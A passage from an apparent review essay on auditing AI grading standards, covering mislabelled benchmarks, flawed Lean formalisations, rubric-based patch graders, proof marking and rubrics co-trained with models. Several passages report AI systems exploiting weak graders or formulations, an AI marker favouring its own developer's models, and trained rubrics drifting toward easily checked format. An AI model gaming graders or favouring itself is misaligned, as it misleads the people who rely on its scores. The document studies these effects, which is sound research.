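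This figure covers the whole benchmark, so it is closer to a true error rate than either of OpenAI's. It still doesn't measure the share of model answers that were graded wrongly, because the changelog doesn't separate wrong keys from unclear wording, and unclear wording can change a grade but doesn't always. For example, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a misstated public problem that several models had solved correctly as printed. A key made for the intended problem would mark those answers wrong.

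### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks every step of a proof, which makes the result far more trustworthy than a check by a human reader. But somebody must first translate the problem into Lean, and the kernel can't check the translation against the original. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes how translations go wrong. Lean's subtraction for natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula that is true on paper may therefore be false in Lean. A translator may also leave out a condition, or write conditions that contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover can then prove the theorem without doing the intended mathematics. In one combinatorics benchmark, an early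 attempt to state that a number was the smallest of its kind allowed such a proof.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, 10,318 statements in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a machine-checkable demonstration that something was wrong. Dividing either number by 10,318 would not give an error rate, because the versions overlap and one statement can trigger several warnings. In one benchmark, 199 of the warnings were about axioms or placeholders that a prover could cite instead of proving anything.

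In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) manually compared 488 competition problems with their Lean translations and found discrepancies in more than half. Some translations were much easier than the original problems, and 16 were impossible to prove as stated. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two AI provers 20 flawed, unprovable statements, and neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. If the auditors label informal solutions by whether a prover can complete the Lean version, they will mark every correct solution wrong when that version is unprovable, and may mark an incomplete solution right when it is oversimplified.

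Some mistakes are already in the original problem before it is translated into Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, many of them unsolved research problems, whose maintainers have fixed 291 unfaithful ones. In at least 83 per cent of those cases, the original wording was clear and the translation was wrong. The others include conventions the original author left unstated and mistakes in the source. Attempts to formalise a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 978 in the standard catalogue, showed that the published wording needed several further conditions.

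Accounts differ on another of Erdős's questions, Problem 124. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the AI system Aristotle solved it by exploiting a weaker formulation than Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* describes an unintended extra assumption that Aristotle's proof did not need. Rerunning the kernel could confirm which assumptions the proof uses, but not what Erdős meant to ask.

The checking software can fail too. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success without an ordinary kernel check, and at least three of the proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on that bug. Epoch AI uses a stricter checker in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) and expects false acceptances to be very rare.

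False rejections are a greater concern, because a correct argument may take an enormous amount of work to formalise. Epoch AI describes an 18-page proof whose Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain. The lack of a Lean proof is therefore weak evidence that an answer is wrong. If auditors keep only answers with Lean proofs, the audit set will over-represent mathematics that is easy to formalise.

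### How wrong labels can favour the worse standard

Suppose an audit set has 100 patches, of which 60 are correct. The tests wrongly reject 12 of the correct ones and make no other mistakes, so 48 patches pass and 52 fail. One standard gives the same verdict as the tests on every patch, and another judges every patch correctly.

| Standard | Verdicts that agree with the tests | Verdicts that are correct |
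|---|---|---|
| Copies the tests | 100 | 88 |
| Perfect | 88 | 100 |

Auditors who have only the tests will see only the middle column and choose the worse standard. The perfect standard accepts 12 of the 52 patches that failed the tests, so it will appear to accept 23 per cent of bad patches, though it accepts none. A significance test won't reveal the mistake, because the tests agree with the copy on all 12 patches where the two standards differ. If the standards agreed with the tests equally often, chance would make all 12 favour the same standard only about once in 2,000 audits. A larger sample with the same faults would only make the auditors more confident in the wrong choice.

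Random label errors do less damage. Suppose a share *e* of the labels is wrong, and a label is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the standard judged that answer correctly. A standard with true accuracy *a* will then agree with the labels at the rate

a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e.

The measured difference between two standards is the true difference multiplied by (1 − 2e). With 12 per cent of labels wrong, a true gain of 10 points is measured as 7.6 points, so the better standard still scores higher on average. The copied standard scores higher in the example because its mistakes are on the same 12 patches as the label errors. This could easily happen in practice, because tests modelled on an official patch tend to fail unusual solutions, and a grader trained on those test results may learn to fail them too.

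The comparison depends only on the answers where the two standards' verdicts differ, so a few wrong labels among them may be enough to change it. In the earlier example of 200 programs, standard B corrected 32 of the old standard's verdicts and spoiled 12. If ten of the 32 apparent corrections were due to wrong labels, the true count would be 22 corrected and 22 spoiled, and the gain would disappear. Ten labels are 5 per cent of the set, less than the error rate Epoch AI first estimated for FrontierMath.

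### Correcting the labels

The answers to recheck first are those on which the standards differ. There are only 44 in the example, so several experts can examine each one. They need to recheck all 44, because reviewing only the 12 that B seems to have graded wrongly could raise B's score but never lower it. When a careful grader disagrees with a label, the label is not always wrong. Gerek and colleagues found that some disagreements between their rubric scores and the tests arose because the tests did not match the task. In other cases the rubric or the judge was wrong, or the judge, which only read the code, missed a defect that stopped it from running.

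The adjudicators should not see the standards' verdicts or the existing label. OpenAI partly followed this practice with SWE-bench Pro by having its engineers form a view of each task before they read the automated analysis. However, every task they received had already been flagged, and reviewers who know this may expect to find faults. Mixing in randomly chosen answers on which the standards agree would reduce that risk. It would also show how common label errors are in the rest of the set, which affects each standard's absolute accuracy even when it does not affect the comparison between standards.

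A second, independent check can expose errors in the first. For a program, someone who has not seen the official patch could write new tests from the task description. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* ask contributors to prove simple facts about each new definition, and they regularly run AI provers that try both to prove and to disprove the statements. A disproof of a known result, or a suspiciously easy proof of a hard one, often means the statement is wrong. AI reviewers are mainly useful for choosing which items people should check. On 92 problems that Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose because they had known errors, GPT-5.2 caught 91 per cent of the errors, but only 24 per cent of its flags were right, so letting it change labels on its own would do more harm than good.

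Auditors can also leave out the answers whose labels remain in doubt. In the example with 100 patches, removing the 12 mislabelled ones leaves both standards correct on all 88 that remain. This removes the false preference, but also the evidence that one standard is better. Doubtful labels may also be more common on hard tasks, so leaving them out could make the audit less informative about those tasks. It is therefore safest to report the comparison three times, with the original labels, with the adjudicated labels and with the doubtful answers removed. If the same standard comes out ahead each time, the faulty labels probably did not decide the result.

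Adjudication can still go wrong if the adjudicators share the new standard's biases. Suppose the new standard overvalues patches with thorough comments, and so do the engineers who recheck the labels. They will change some labels in its favour, and the audit will wrongly classify the new standard as a refinement. Hiding the new standard's verdicts from the engineers does not help, because they would reach the same verdicts anyway.

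AI judges can also miss errors. Ospanov and colleagues compared an AI judge with human experts on Lean translations by the AI system Herald. When Herald had 128 attempts at each problem, the judge passed about 97 per cent of the translations and the experts passed about 66 per cent. With one attempt per problem, the judge was slightly stricter than the experts, passing about 50 per cent to their 57 per cent. The pattern probably reversed because 128 attempts gave Herald many chances to produce a wrong translation that the judge would accept.

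The best protection is to require evidence that anyone can check before a label changes, such as an input on which the program fails, a counterexample to a theorem, or a function name that the tests require but the task description omits. Some disputes can't be settled this way because they are partly a matter of opinion, such as whether a programmer could reasonably have inferred an unstated requirement, even when the task comes with tests. In these cases, the auditors can recruit one group of adjudicators who use the old standard and another who use the new one. If the two groups disagree, the label depends on the standard being tested and cannot serve as ground truth for that answer.

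## Experiments that grade the same answers under different standards

Several studies apply more than one standard or grader to the same computer code, mathematical proofs or responses to difficult questions, or come close to doing so. Few were designed to compare an old standard with its replacement. More often they compared a single standard with test results, or a model grader with human experts, and the evidence about changed standards comes from side experiments.

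### Rubrics written for each programming task

Gerek and colleagues studied how well a grader can tell working patches from broken ones without running any code. They collected 7,299 patches that 15 AI systems had submitted for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Just over half had passed the tests. The researchers kept the patches and test results fixed while varying the rubrics and the grader's settings.

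Each task has its own rubric. An agent running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives the task description and the code from before the fix. It explores the code and writes yes-or-no criteria under four headings: where the patch makes its changes, whether it does what the description asks, whether it damages anything else (for example by weakening existing tests), and how the new code should behave when it runs. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, and the instructions tell the agent to write only criteria that any correct solution could meet. The agent never sees the official patch, but the patch's length determines how many criteria the agent aims for:

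N = min(60, round(8 + L / 12)),

where L is the number of lines that the official patch changes. Most official patches are short, so the median rubric has ten criteria.

A second model, GPT-5.4, receives the description, a patch and the criteria without their weights, and marks each criterion as met or unmet. The score is the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight. If a rubric had criteria weighted 3, 2 and 1, a patch that missed only the second would score 4/6, or 0.67.

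The average AUROC of 0.826 covers only the 400 tasks with both passing and failing patches, because AUROC can't be calculated without both. It leaves out 65 tasks that no system solved, which are probably among the hardest. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a usable pass mark. Passing patches scored 0.836 on average and failing ones 0.513, but a pass mark of 0.836 would still accept 17.9 per cent of the failing patches.

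In one side experiment, the researchers scored the same 545 patches with three sets of rubrics that averaged about 10, 12 and 23 criteria per rubric. The AUROCs were 0.751, 0.754 and 0.754, so doubling the number of criteria made no visible difference. The patches came from a single project, and only 32 of its tasks had both passing and failing patches, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

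The researchers also scored patches using the criteria under one heading at a time. Criteria about the location of the changes gave an AUROC of 0.773, those about the description 0.766 and those about behaviour 0.760. Criteria about damage to other code gave only 0.583, because a patch can leave everything else intact without fixing the bug. A revised rubric that gave those criteria much more weight would probably predict test results less well, even if it described good engineering practice more fully.

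In an experiment on 100 tasks, new rubrics changed the scores about four times as much as regrading did. For each task, the researchers chose four patches: the official one and the submissions with the lowest, median and highest scores. They first kept the rubric fixed and had the judge grade every patch five times. The standard deviation of a patch's five scores averaged 0.020. They then had the agent write three separate rubrics for each task, had the judge grade every patch five times under each rubric, and averaged each set of five scores. The standard deviation of a patch's three averages was 0.081. Averaging removes most of the judge's inconsistency, so this variation comes mainly from the rubrics.

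With a fixed rubric, the four patches kept the same order in all five gradings for 63 of the 100 tasks. Any two of the separately written rubrics agreed on the order for only 33 to 37 tasks. Yet the average AUROC was similar for the three sets, at 0.842, 0.842 and 0.818. Rewriting the rubrics therefore changed which patches the grader misjudged much more than how many it misjudged. An auditor who compared one old rubric with one new rubric on a few tasks could easily mistake this variation for refinement or corruption.

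Gerek and colleagues revised their standard once. An automated search rewrote the instructions for the agent that writes the rubrics, and the researchers chose the best of 16 versions. It scored 0.897 on a validation set, compared with 0.838 for the handwritten original. But this measure gave full credit for any failing patch that scored below 1, so a broken patch at 0.95 got the same credit as one at 0.05. The researchers did not calculate the AUROC under both versions, and they warn against reading the two figures as a before-and-after comparison. The study therefore shows that the final rubrics predict test results fairly well, but not that the revision improved their predictions.

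The verdicts on single patches also need caution. Four systems submitted patches that made the same effective change to a setting in the web framework Django and changed nothing else. Three scored 0.76 and the fourth 0.24. The judge used the same rubric each time, so it must have scored at least one of them wrongly.

### From final answers to whole proofs

Marking whole proofs instead of final answers changes the standard, because a right answer with a gap in its argument no longer earns full marks. An answer key can't reveal such gaps, so researchers have compared graders' marks with those of experts.

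*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which all require proofs. Leading models already rivalled top human contestants in competitions that mark only numerical answers. Each model tried every problem four times, producing 264 solutions. The four markers had each been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two of them independently marked each solution out of seven points, using a scheme based on solutions they had checked. The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven models averaged two points or fewer. In the first round, the markers didn't know which model had written each solution. The four best models were added later, and their solutions were not fully anonymous.

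Petrov and colleagues then had three AI models mark the same solutions. Each received the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked answer. The table groups the 11 models by the experts' marks and gives the average total for each group:

| Marker | Four best models | Other seven models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10.0 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| o4-mini | 13.7 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
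| Claude 3.7 | 19.9 | 16.2 | 3.7 |
| o3-mini | 19.9 | 18.1 | 1.9 |

All three AI markers gave higher marks than the experts. o3-mini was also much worse at separating strong work from weak, since leniency alone would not have reduced the difference between the groups from 8.5 to 1.9. It gave its highest total, 23.8, to QwQ, a model the experts had given 1.2.

o4-mini preserved most of the difference but favoured models from OpenAI, its own developer. It gave OpenAI's o1-pro 12.8 points and xAI's Grok 3 only 5.1, although the experts had given them 1.2 and 2.0. Petrov and colleagues estimate that it awarded OpenAI's models 41.3 per cent more points. A team that replaced its human markers with o4-mini would get a plausible-looking ranking in which this preference was hard to see.

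These scores soon became outdated. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, included the same six problems in a larger test. By the summer of 2025, Grok 4 Heavy had the best score on them, 76 per cent, but it scored only 11 per cent on 18 newly written problems. Luong and colleagues suspect overfitting. An experimental version of Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 69 per cent on the original six problems and 61 per cent on the new ones.

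The larger test also shows how a ranking can change with the standard. It has one set of 400 problems with short answers and another of 60 that require proofs, which experts marked from 0 to 7. On short answers, OpenAI's o3 scored 61.1 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 60.8. On the easier half of the proof problems, o3 scored 54.8 per cent and R1 29.0, and on the harder half they scored 20.5 and 3.8. Grok 4 scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on short answers (73.1 per cent to 71.8) but much lower on the harder proofs (18.6 to 37.6).

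R1 may be guessing answers it can't justify, but the two sets contain different problems, so it may instead do worse on the topics or difficulty levels in the proof set. To isolate the change of standard, markers would have to grade each solution twice, once for its final answer and once for its argument. Luong and colleagues also used these benchmarks while developing Gemini Deep Think, which could have given that model an advantage.

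The USAMO results show why grading standards should be compared on the same answers. Petrov and colleagues' markers gave o3 about 22 per cent and the May version of R1 30 per cent. Luong and colleagues, who cite the same version of R1, report 52 per cent for o3 and zero for R1 on the same problems. The first team averaged four attempts, while the second apparently used one. R1's zero is surprising because the first team gave it full marks on all four attempts at the first problem. Either the new attempt was much worse or the second team's markers were much stricter, and having both teams mark the same solutions would show which.

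Luong and colleagues compared AI graders with human graders on the same answers. For short answers, a grader based on Gemini 2.5 Pro received the answer key and agreed with the human graders on 791 of 800 solutions. Proofs were harder to grade, even though a second grader based on the same model received a reference solution and marking guidelines. Its average marks for 14 publicly available models had a correlation with the experts' marks of 0.96 for the easier problems and 0.93 for the harder ones. For 170 of Google's internal systems, the correlation was 0.87.

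A close correlation between averages can hide many wrong marks, because generous and harsh errors on different proofs partly cancel. Luong and colleagues therefore also tested graders on 1,000 single proofs, without a reference solution or guidelines. Graders had to put each proof into one of four categories: correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The most accurate grader, o3, matched the experts on 54 per cent of proofs, whereas random guessing would match about 25 per cent. The researchers attribute the contrast between this result and the close correlation to both averaging and the missing reference material. Both conditions changed at once, so the results can't be used to separate their effects. The researchers also found that their proof grader sometimes missed large logical errors and was too harsh on unusual but correct solutions.

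An audit of a change from answer marking to proof marking therefore has to cover the grader as well as the marking scheme. The choice of grader hardly matters when short answers are checked against a key, but when proofs are marked, a team that adopts a better standard and uses a poor grader could get less accurate results than before.

### Pairs of right and wrong answers

*JudgeBench* (2024) tests how well AI judges choose the better of two answers. Many earlier benchmarks used people's preferences as labels, so a judge could score well by favouring the style people preferred, without detecting errors. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), JudgeBench takes hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding from existing datasets, and pairs answers so that the label depends on which one is objectively correct. The judge sees each pair in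 both orders, which reduces the effect of any bias towards the first answer. The review adds that even strong models such as GPT-4o often did only slightly better than guessing, though that result is from 2024 and GPT-4o is no longer a strong model.

Most experiments on revising rubrics lack labels showing which answers are correct. *Rubricon* (2026), for example, reports that two rounds of adding and removing criteria increased a measure of alignment with expert-written rubrics by 17.6 per cent. This suggests that the revised rubrics score answers more like the experts' rubrics do, but the experiment doesn't test whether either set favours correct answers.

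Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, measured accuracy on 350 JudgeBench pairs before and after revising rubrics. GPT-4o had written both answers in every pair, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising a stronger model's work. A model first wrote a rubric for each question after reading eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If more than two samples met a criterion, the model split it into narrower ones. It discarded criteria that overlapped with others or favoured a weak model's answers over a stronger model's. The process stopped after 15 rejected proposals. The average rubric grew from about 7 criteria to about 20. Finally, the researchers gave less weight to criteria that tended to produce the same verdicts, so that one quality would not count several times.

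The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge chose the correct answer. The judge also wrote the rubrics, so only the standard changes within a column.

| Rubric | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 57.4 |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| Written after reading sample answers | 66.8 | 56.0 |
| Revised, equal weights | 70.0 | 61.1 |
| Revised, adjusted weights | 73.3 | 64.8 |

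A rubric written from the question alone made both judges less accurate than having no rubric. Shen and colleagues suggest that generic criteria distracted the judges. Their headline gain of 17.7 points compares the final rubric with no rubric, and revision had a smaller effect. Revising the criteria added 3.2 points for GPT-4o and 5.1 for Llama, and adjusting the weights added another 3.3 and 3.7, respectively.

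A gain of 3.2 points on 350 pairs is about 11 more correct verdicts. By McNemar's test, a gain of that size is unlikely to be due to chance only if no more than about 31 verdicts changed in total. The gain also depends on when the revision stops. Shen and colleagues tested stopping after 5, 10, 15 and 20 rejected proposals on JudgeBench itself. With equal weights, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 66.3 per cent, slightly below the unrevised rubric, to 70.0 per cent, at the setting used for the main results. With adjusted weights, accuracy stayed between 71.4 and 73.3 per cent, so the evidence is stronger for the full revision than for rewriting the criteria alone.

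The sample answers may explain even more of the improvement. When all of them came from GPT-4o, accuracy with the fully revised rubric fell from 73.3 to 62.3 per cent. With equal weights it fell to 57.4, barely above the 55.6 that GPT-4o achieved with no rubric. Shen and colleagues think that good answers from a different model expose the rubric writer to other ways of reasoning. Alternatively, Gemini 2.5 Pro may have solved more of the questions, in which case the rubric writer could have learned the correct results from its answers. A criterion such as "states that the probability is 3/8" gives the grader the answer to the question.

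### What a reference answer adds

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues studied how well judges grade without a reliable answer key in *No Free Labels* (2025). They corrected by hand the wrong reference answers in MT-Bench, an existing benchmark. They also created BFF-Bench, a set of 160 mathematics and reasoning questions from business and finance with reference answers written by human experts. A judge's ability to answer a question significantly affected how well it could judge whether other answers to that question were correct.

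If a judge miscalculates the yearly cost of a loan, it may reject a right answer that differs from its own result, or accept a wrong one that contains the same mistake. With a correct reference, the judge only has to decide whether two figures mean the same thing, which is much easier than doing the calculation. This is probably why Luong and colleagues' grader did so well on short answers.

A reference answer can also leave the rubric with little effect on grades, which may be why changing the instructions hardly mattered in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment. Two standards that seem equivalent when the grader has a reference answer might produce very different grades without one.

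If a new standard tells the grader to consult a reference and accuracy rises, the gain could come from the reference or from the new criteria. Another four-way comparison can separate the two by testing the old and new criteria, each with and without the reference. If the old criteria do just as well once the grader has the reference, the gain comes from the reference. If the new criteria also produce more accurate grades than the old ones without the reference, they have improved the grader's own judgement. The distinction matters little to a team that will always have a reference, but for tasks without one, only the improvement measured without the reference is relevant.

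The rubrics in Shen and colleagues' experiment may contain part of the answer key, so someone would need to grade the pairs again without the criteria that state a result. If accuracy stayed near 73 per cent, the remaining criteria would account for the improvement. If it fell towards 62 per cent, much of the apparent refinement would have come from a stronger model's solutions.

A reference solution isn't enough to ensure accurate grading when the grader has to follow an argument. Petrov and colleagues gave every AI marker a verified solution, and two of the three still awarded points freely for unjustified steps. Because a theorem can be proved in many ways, a correct proof may look nothing like the reference, and a flawed one may resemble it closely. The grader has to judge the steps that differ, so the result still depends partly on the standard and the grader's own ability.

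### When models train against the standard

A fixed set of answers comes from models that have not yet been trained to satisfy the new standard. Suppose 80 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones explain how the writer checked the result. A criterion that rewards this explanation then helps separate the two. If a model later learns to add one to every answer, whether or not it checked anything, the criterion becomes useless. Auditing the original answers would not reveal this problem in advance. Zhou's AI judge similarly became worse at catching wrong answers, although the judge itself had not changed.

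The USAMO solutions may show traces of an earlier standard. Models that train on problems with numerical answers usually have to put the final answer in a box so that a program can find it. Petrov and colleagues found that many models did this even when the problem asked only for a proof. On one problem, QwQ worked out that every even number met the conditions but then boxed only 2. Models also claimed that patterns in a few small cases held in general, which often gives the right final answer but doesn't prove it. Petrov and colleagues attribute the boxing to the training method, but they did not retrain any model to confirm this.

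The more accurate standard may not be the better one to train on. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that giving judges a finer rating scale often improved the models trained on their ratings, without consistently making the judges more accurate. A very accurate standard could also fail to help a weak model improve, because if it rejects every answer, it doesn't show which attempts were closer to being right.

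Shen and colleagues trained two small models with their revised rubrics as the reward. The reward for one, Qwen3-4B, rose by about 150 to 160 per cent, compared with 10 to 20 per cent under earlier kinds of rubric. But the rubrics determined the reward, so the increase could mean better answers or just more skill at meeting the criteria. Results on HealthBench-Hard, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, are better evidence because those criteria were not used in training. Qwen3-4B gained 16.0 points there for following instructions and 12.5 for completeness, but only 5.5 for accuracy.

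If the grader is itself being trained, its verdicts on the original answers may also go out of date. In *RecurSE* (2026), continued training raised a judge's accuracy on one test set from 73.7 to 75.9 per cent but lowered it on another from 95.3 to 89.7 per cent.

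## Training runs in which the standard keeps changing

Some training methods revise the rubric many times while the graded model learns, usually because a fixed rubric stops distinguishing between the model's answers. If the model writes eight answers to a question and all eight meet every criterion, they get the same score, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. A revised rubric can separate the answers again, but the ones it scores higher are not necessarily better. The methods below differ mainly in how they decide which revisions to keep.

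### Treating newer answers as better

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, trained one model, Qwen3-8B, to write both the answers and the rubrics for grading them. A much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, applies the rubrics and never changes. Training alternates between two phases of 50 steps, where a step is one update of the larger model. In the first phase the model writes eight answers to each question, and the scores from the small judge serve as the reward. In the second phase the model practises writing rubrics. The judge applies each new rubric to a pair of answers, one of which counts as the better, and the rubric earns

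0.7 × (score of the better answer − score of the worse) + 0.3 × format,

where format is 1 if the rubric has the required layout and 0 if it doesn't.

Li and colleagues pair answers and label one as better without using human judgments or an answer key. Their main method pairs the model's current answer with one from 20 to 100 steps earlier and treats the newer one as better, on the grounds that the model improves during training. In a second kind of pair, the worse answer responds to a guess at the question instead of the question itself. In a third, the better answer comes from a model that could read the rubric. They describe the default setting as including all three kinds, but when they compare settings, they attribute the main results to the first kind alone.

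If training makes the answers worse in some respect, the first method trains the rubric to reward the decline. Checking for this requires labels from outside the training run, such as those in JudgeBench, which are based on which answer in a pair is objectively correct. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. "Untrained" means that Qwen3-8B wrote the rubrics without being trained to do so. RLCER also trains rubrics alongside the model, but it selects criteria by how well they track the correctness of final answers. Li and colleagues ran it on mathematics problems for comparison.

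| Domain (pairs) | Small judge, untrained | Small judge, EvoLM | Small judge, RLCER | 8B judge, untrained | 8B judge, EvoLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (154) | 34.4 | 45.5 | 43.5 | 48.1 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning (98) | 38.8 | 39.8 | 40.8 | 33.7 | 68.4 |
| Mathematics (56) | 30.4 | 30.4 | 48.2 | 53.6 | 66.1 |
| Coding (42) | 42.9 | 61.9 | 64.3 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| All (350) | 36.0 | 43.4 | 46.0 | 46.6 | 62.3 |

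Many of the figures are below 50 per cent, presumably because the judge scores the two answers separately and a tie counts as a failure. With the small judge, EvoLM's rubrics did much better on coding (eight more pairs out of 42) but no better on mathematics. They did better only on mathematics with the larger judge. An audit using one judge and one subject could therefore have found either a clear refinement or no change.

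RLCER's rubrics picked the correct answer in 27 of the 56 mathematics pairs, compared with 17 for EvoLM's, and the two methods differed by no more than about two points in the other subjects. This would be expected if checking a standard against known answers keeps it accurate mainly on the kind of task that supplied the answers. But this is one comparison on a small set, and the two methods also used different training questions.

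### Whether the trained models improved

Li and colleagues also tested the trained models' own answers on twelve benchmarks, most of which have an answer key or tests. The EvoLM model averaged 69.3 per cent, compared with 67.5 for a model trained with rubrics from untrained Qwen3-8B and 66.7 for one trained with rubrics from GPT-4.1. The whole advantage comes from two programming benchmarks, HumanEval+, where the EvoLM model scored 86.2 per cent and the model trained with Qwen3-8B's rubrics scored 73.7, and MBPP+, where they scored 68.5 and 58.4. On the other ten benchmarks, the EvoLM model averaged about 0.2 points less than the model trained with Qwen3-8B's rubrics and the same as the one trained with GPT-4.1's.

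Even the programming gains may have little to do with better rubrics. In one variant, Li and colleagues rewarded rubrics only for putting the two answers in the right order, not for a wider gap between them or a correct layout. By the end of training, 77 per cent of the variant's rubrics were malformed, yet the model averaged 69.5 per cent overall and scored 88.8 on HumanEval+, both slightly better than the main version.

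The grader that did best on the JudgeBench pairs produced the worst model. Skywork-RM-V2, a reward model that uses no rubric, scored the correct answer higher in 79.1 per cent of pairs, but the model trained on its scores averaged 59.7 per cent on the twelve benchmarks. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to exploit a grader that can't adapt. That can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained rubric writer didn't adapt either, and the model trained with it reached 67.5 per cent.

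### A criterion that contains the answer

Li and colleagues followed several questions through training, including one that asks for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. For this question, the untrained model wrote a rubric with five equally weighted criteria, such as "Correctly calculates the maximum area." After 1,000 training steps, the rubric had three criteria. The first carries 80 per cent of the weight and requires "the correct maximum area of 144, derived from the given perimeter of 48". Correct use of the formulas carries 15 per cent and a logical explanation 5 per cent.

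The same tendency appears across 100 test prompts. After training, the share of criteria that were only short labels, such as "Keyword Frequency", fell from 21.9 to 0.3 per cent, and the share that named a specific value rose from 6.9 to 19.3 per cent. The average criterion grew from 59 to 112 characters during training. Li and colleagues explain that a small judge can match a response against a concrete description more reliably than it can assess overall quality, so concrete criteria produce wider gaps in the scores and earn more reward.

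For the rectangle problem, this standard is better for checking the final answer but worse for assessing the argument. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge can look for "144" but may not be able to follow an optimisation argument. However, a response that states 144 and justifies it with nonsense still gets about 0.80. The rubric's writer also has to solve the problem first, which is the difficult part of the grading. As with Shen and colleagues' rubrics, some of the improvement on JudgeBench may therefore come from answers in the criteria.

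On a writing task, the trained rubric looks more like a shift towards what is easy to check. The task is to write a three-paragraph summary about AI in software development, with bracketed titles, a keyword to repeat and two forbidden words. The untrained rubric puts half the weight on suitability for the audience, depth and accuracy, and flow. The trained rubric puts 80 per cent on the format and keywords and 20 per cent on the content. It is worded more clearly, and a judge can apply it more consistently, but a dull or inaccurate summary that follows the format scores higher than it would under the untrained rubric. Similarly, in a rubric for replies to someone who feels constant dread, the weight on empathetic language fell from 30 to 10 per cent between steps 100 and 1,000.

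More specific criteria aren't necessarily more accurate. During RLCER's training, the share of criteria that were short labels rose from 15.3 to 28.1 per cent, and few criteria named a value. Its rubrics still did better than EvoLM's on the mathematics pairs.

The rectangle rubric works only if the number in it is correct. Suppose the rubric writer had miscalculated the area as 128. A response with the right answer could then score at most 0.20, while one that answered 128 would score at least 0.80. The judge isn't instructed to solve the problem itself and probably couldn't. Since the same model writes the answers and the rubrics, it is likely to make the same mistake in both.

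Further training might not remove the mistake. Suppose 30 per cent of the older answers say 128, but 50 per cent of the newer ones do because the rubric has been rewarding it. The rest say 144. The criterion with 128 gives the newer answers an average lead of 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.16, so it earns a positive reward. A corrected criterion with 144 would put them 0.16 behind, so it would earn a negative reward. The update favours the criterion for whichever answer is becoming more common, so it would favour the correct criterion only if the model were moving towards 144.

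The rise in specific values doesn't show whether they are correct, because Li and colleagues used automatic pattern matching to count any number, formula or exact string. Extra detail can also introduce errors. For example, at step 500, the rectangle criterion described the answer as "the square of half the perimeter divided by 2", which gives 288 if the division comes last. On problems with an answer key, auditors can catch such errors by comparing the values in the criteria with the key.

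### Keeping the old rubric's order

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, reproduced EvoLM's alternating training and measured how often all eight answers to a question got the same score. The share was between 27 and 32 per cent up to step 800 and rose to 44 per cent at step 1,000. Their own method, RACE, uses the same two models but starts revising rubrics when high, nearly identical scores become common, rather than on a fixed timetable, and stops when the revisions bring little further improvement.

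The training pairs come from questions on which the answers differ but their scores barely do. RACE saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each such question. A new rubric then earns

new gap / max(old gap, 0.05), limited to the range from −1 to 1,

where the gap is the score of the answer that the old rubric ranked higher minus the score of the other. If the old rubric gave 0.86 to a flawed answer and 0.80 to a correct one, the old gap is 0.06. A new rubric that scores them 0.90 and 0.60 earns the maximum reward of 1. One that puts the correct answer ahead by the same amount earns −1. RACE therefore trains each new standard to repeat the old one's preferences more emphatically, on the very pairs where the old one had the weakest grounds for a preference.

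Giving the answers different scores isn't always desirable. In 95.5 per cent of the cases with identical scores, every answer scored at least 0.8. Chen and colleagues conclude that the rubric had become too easy for the model. But if all eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct, they should get equal scores for correctness, and any difference in their scores has to come from something else, such as style or the amount of explanation. Auditors could check how often this happens on problems with an answer key.

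The table gives each trained model's accuracy on the eight benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used for their main comparison.

| Benchmark | Untrained rubrics | EvoLM | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.5 | 95.8 | 95.9 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 58.4 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 66.8 | 67.6 | 72.3 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 56.9 | 54.2 | 56.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 84.3 | 82.3 | 83.9 |
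| AGI-Eval (human exams) | 83.9 | 86.4 | 87.5 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 83.4 | 85.3 | 86.1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 31.7 | 30.5 | 33.8 |
| Average | 70.1 | 71.3 | 73.0 |

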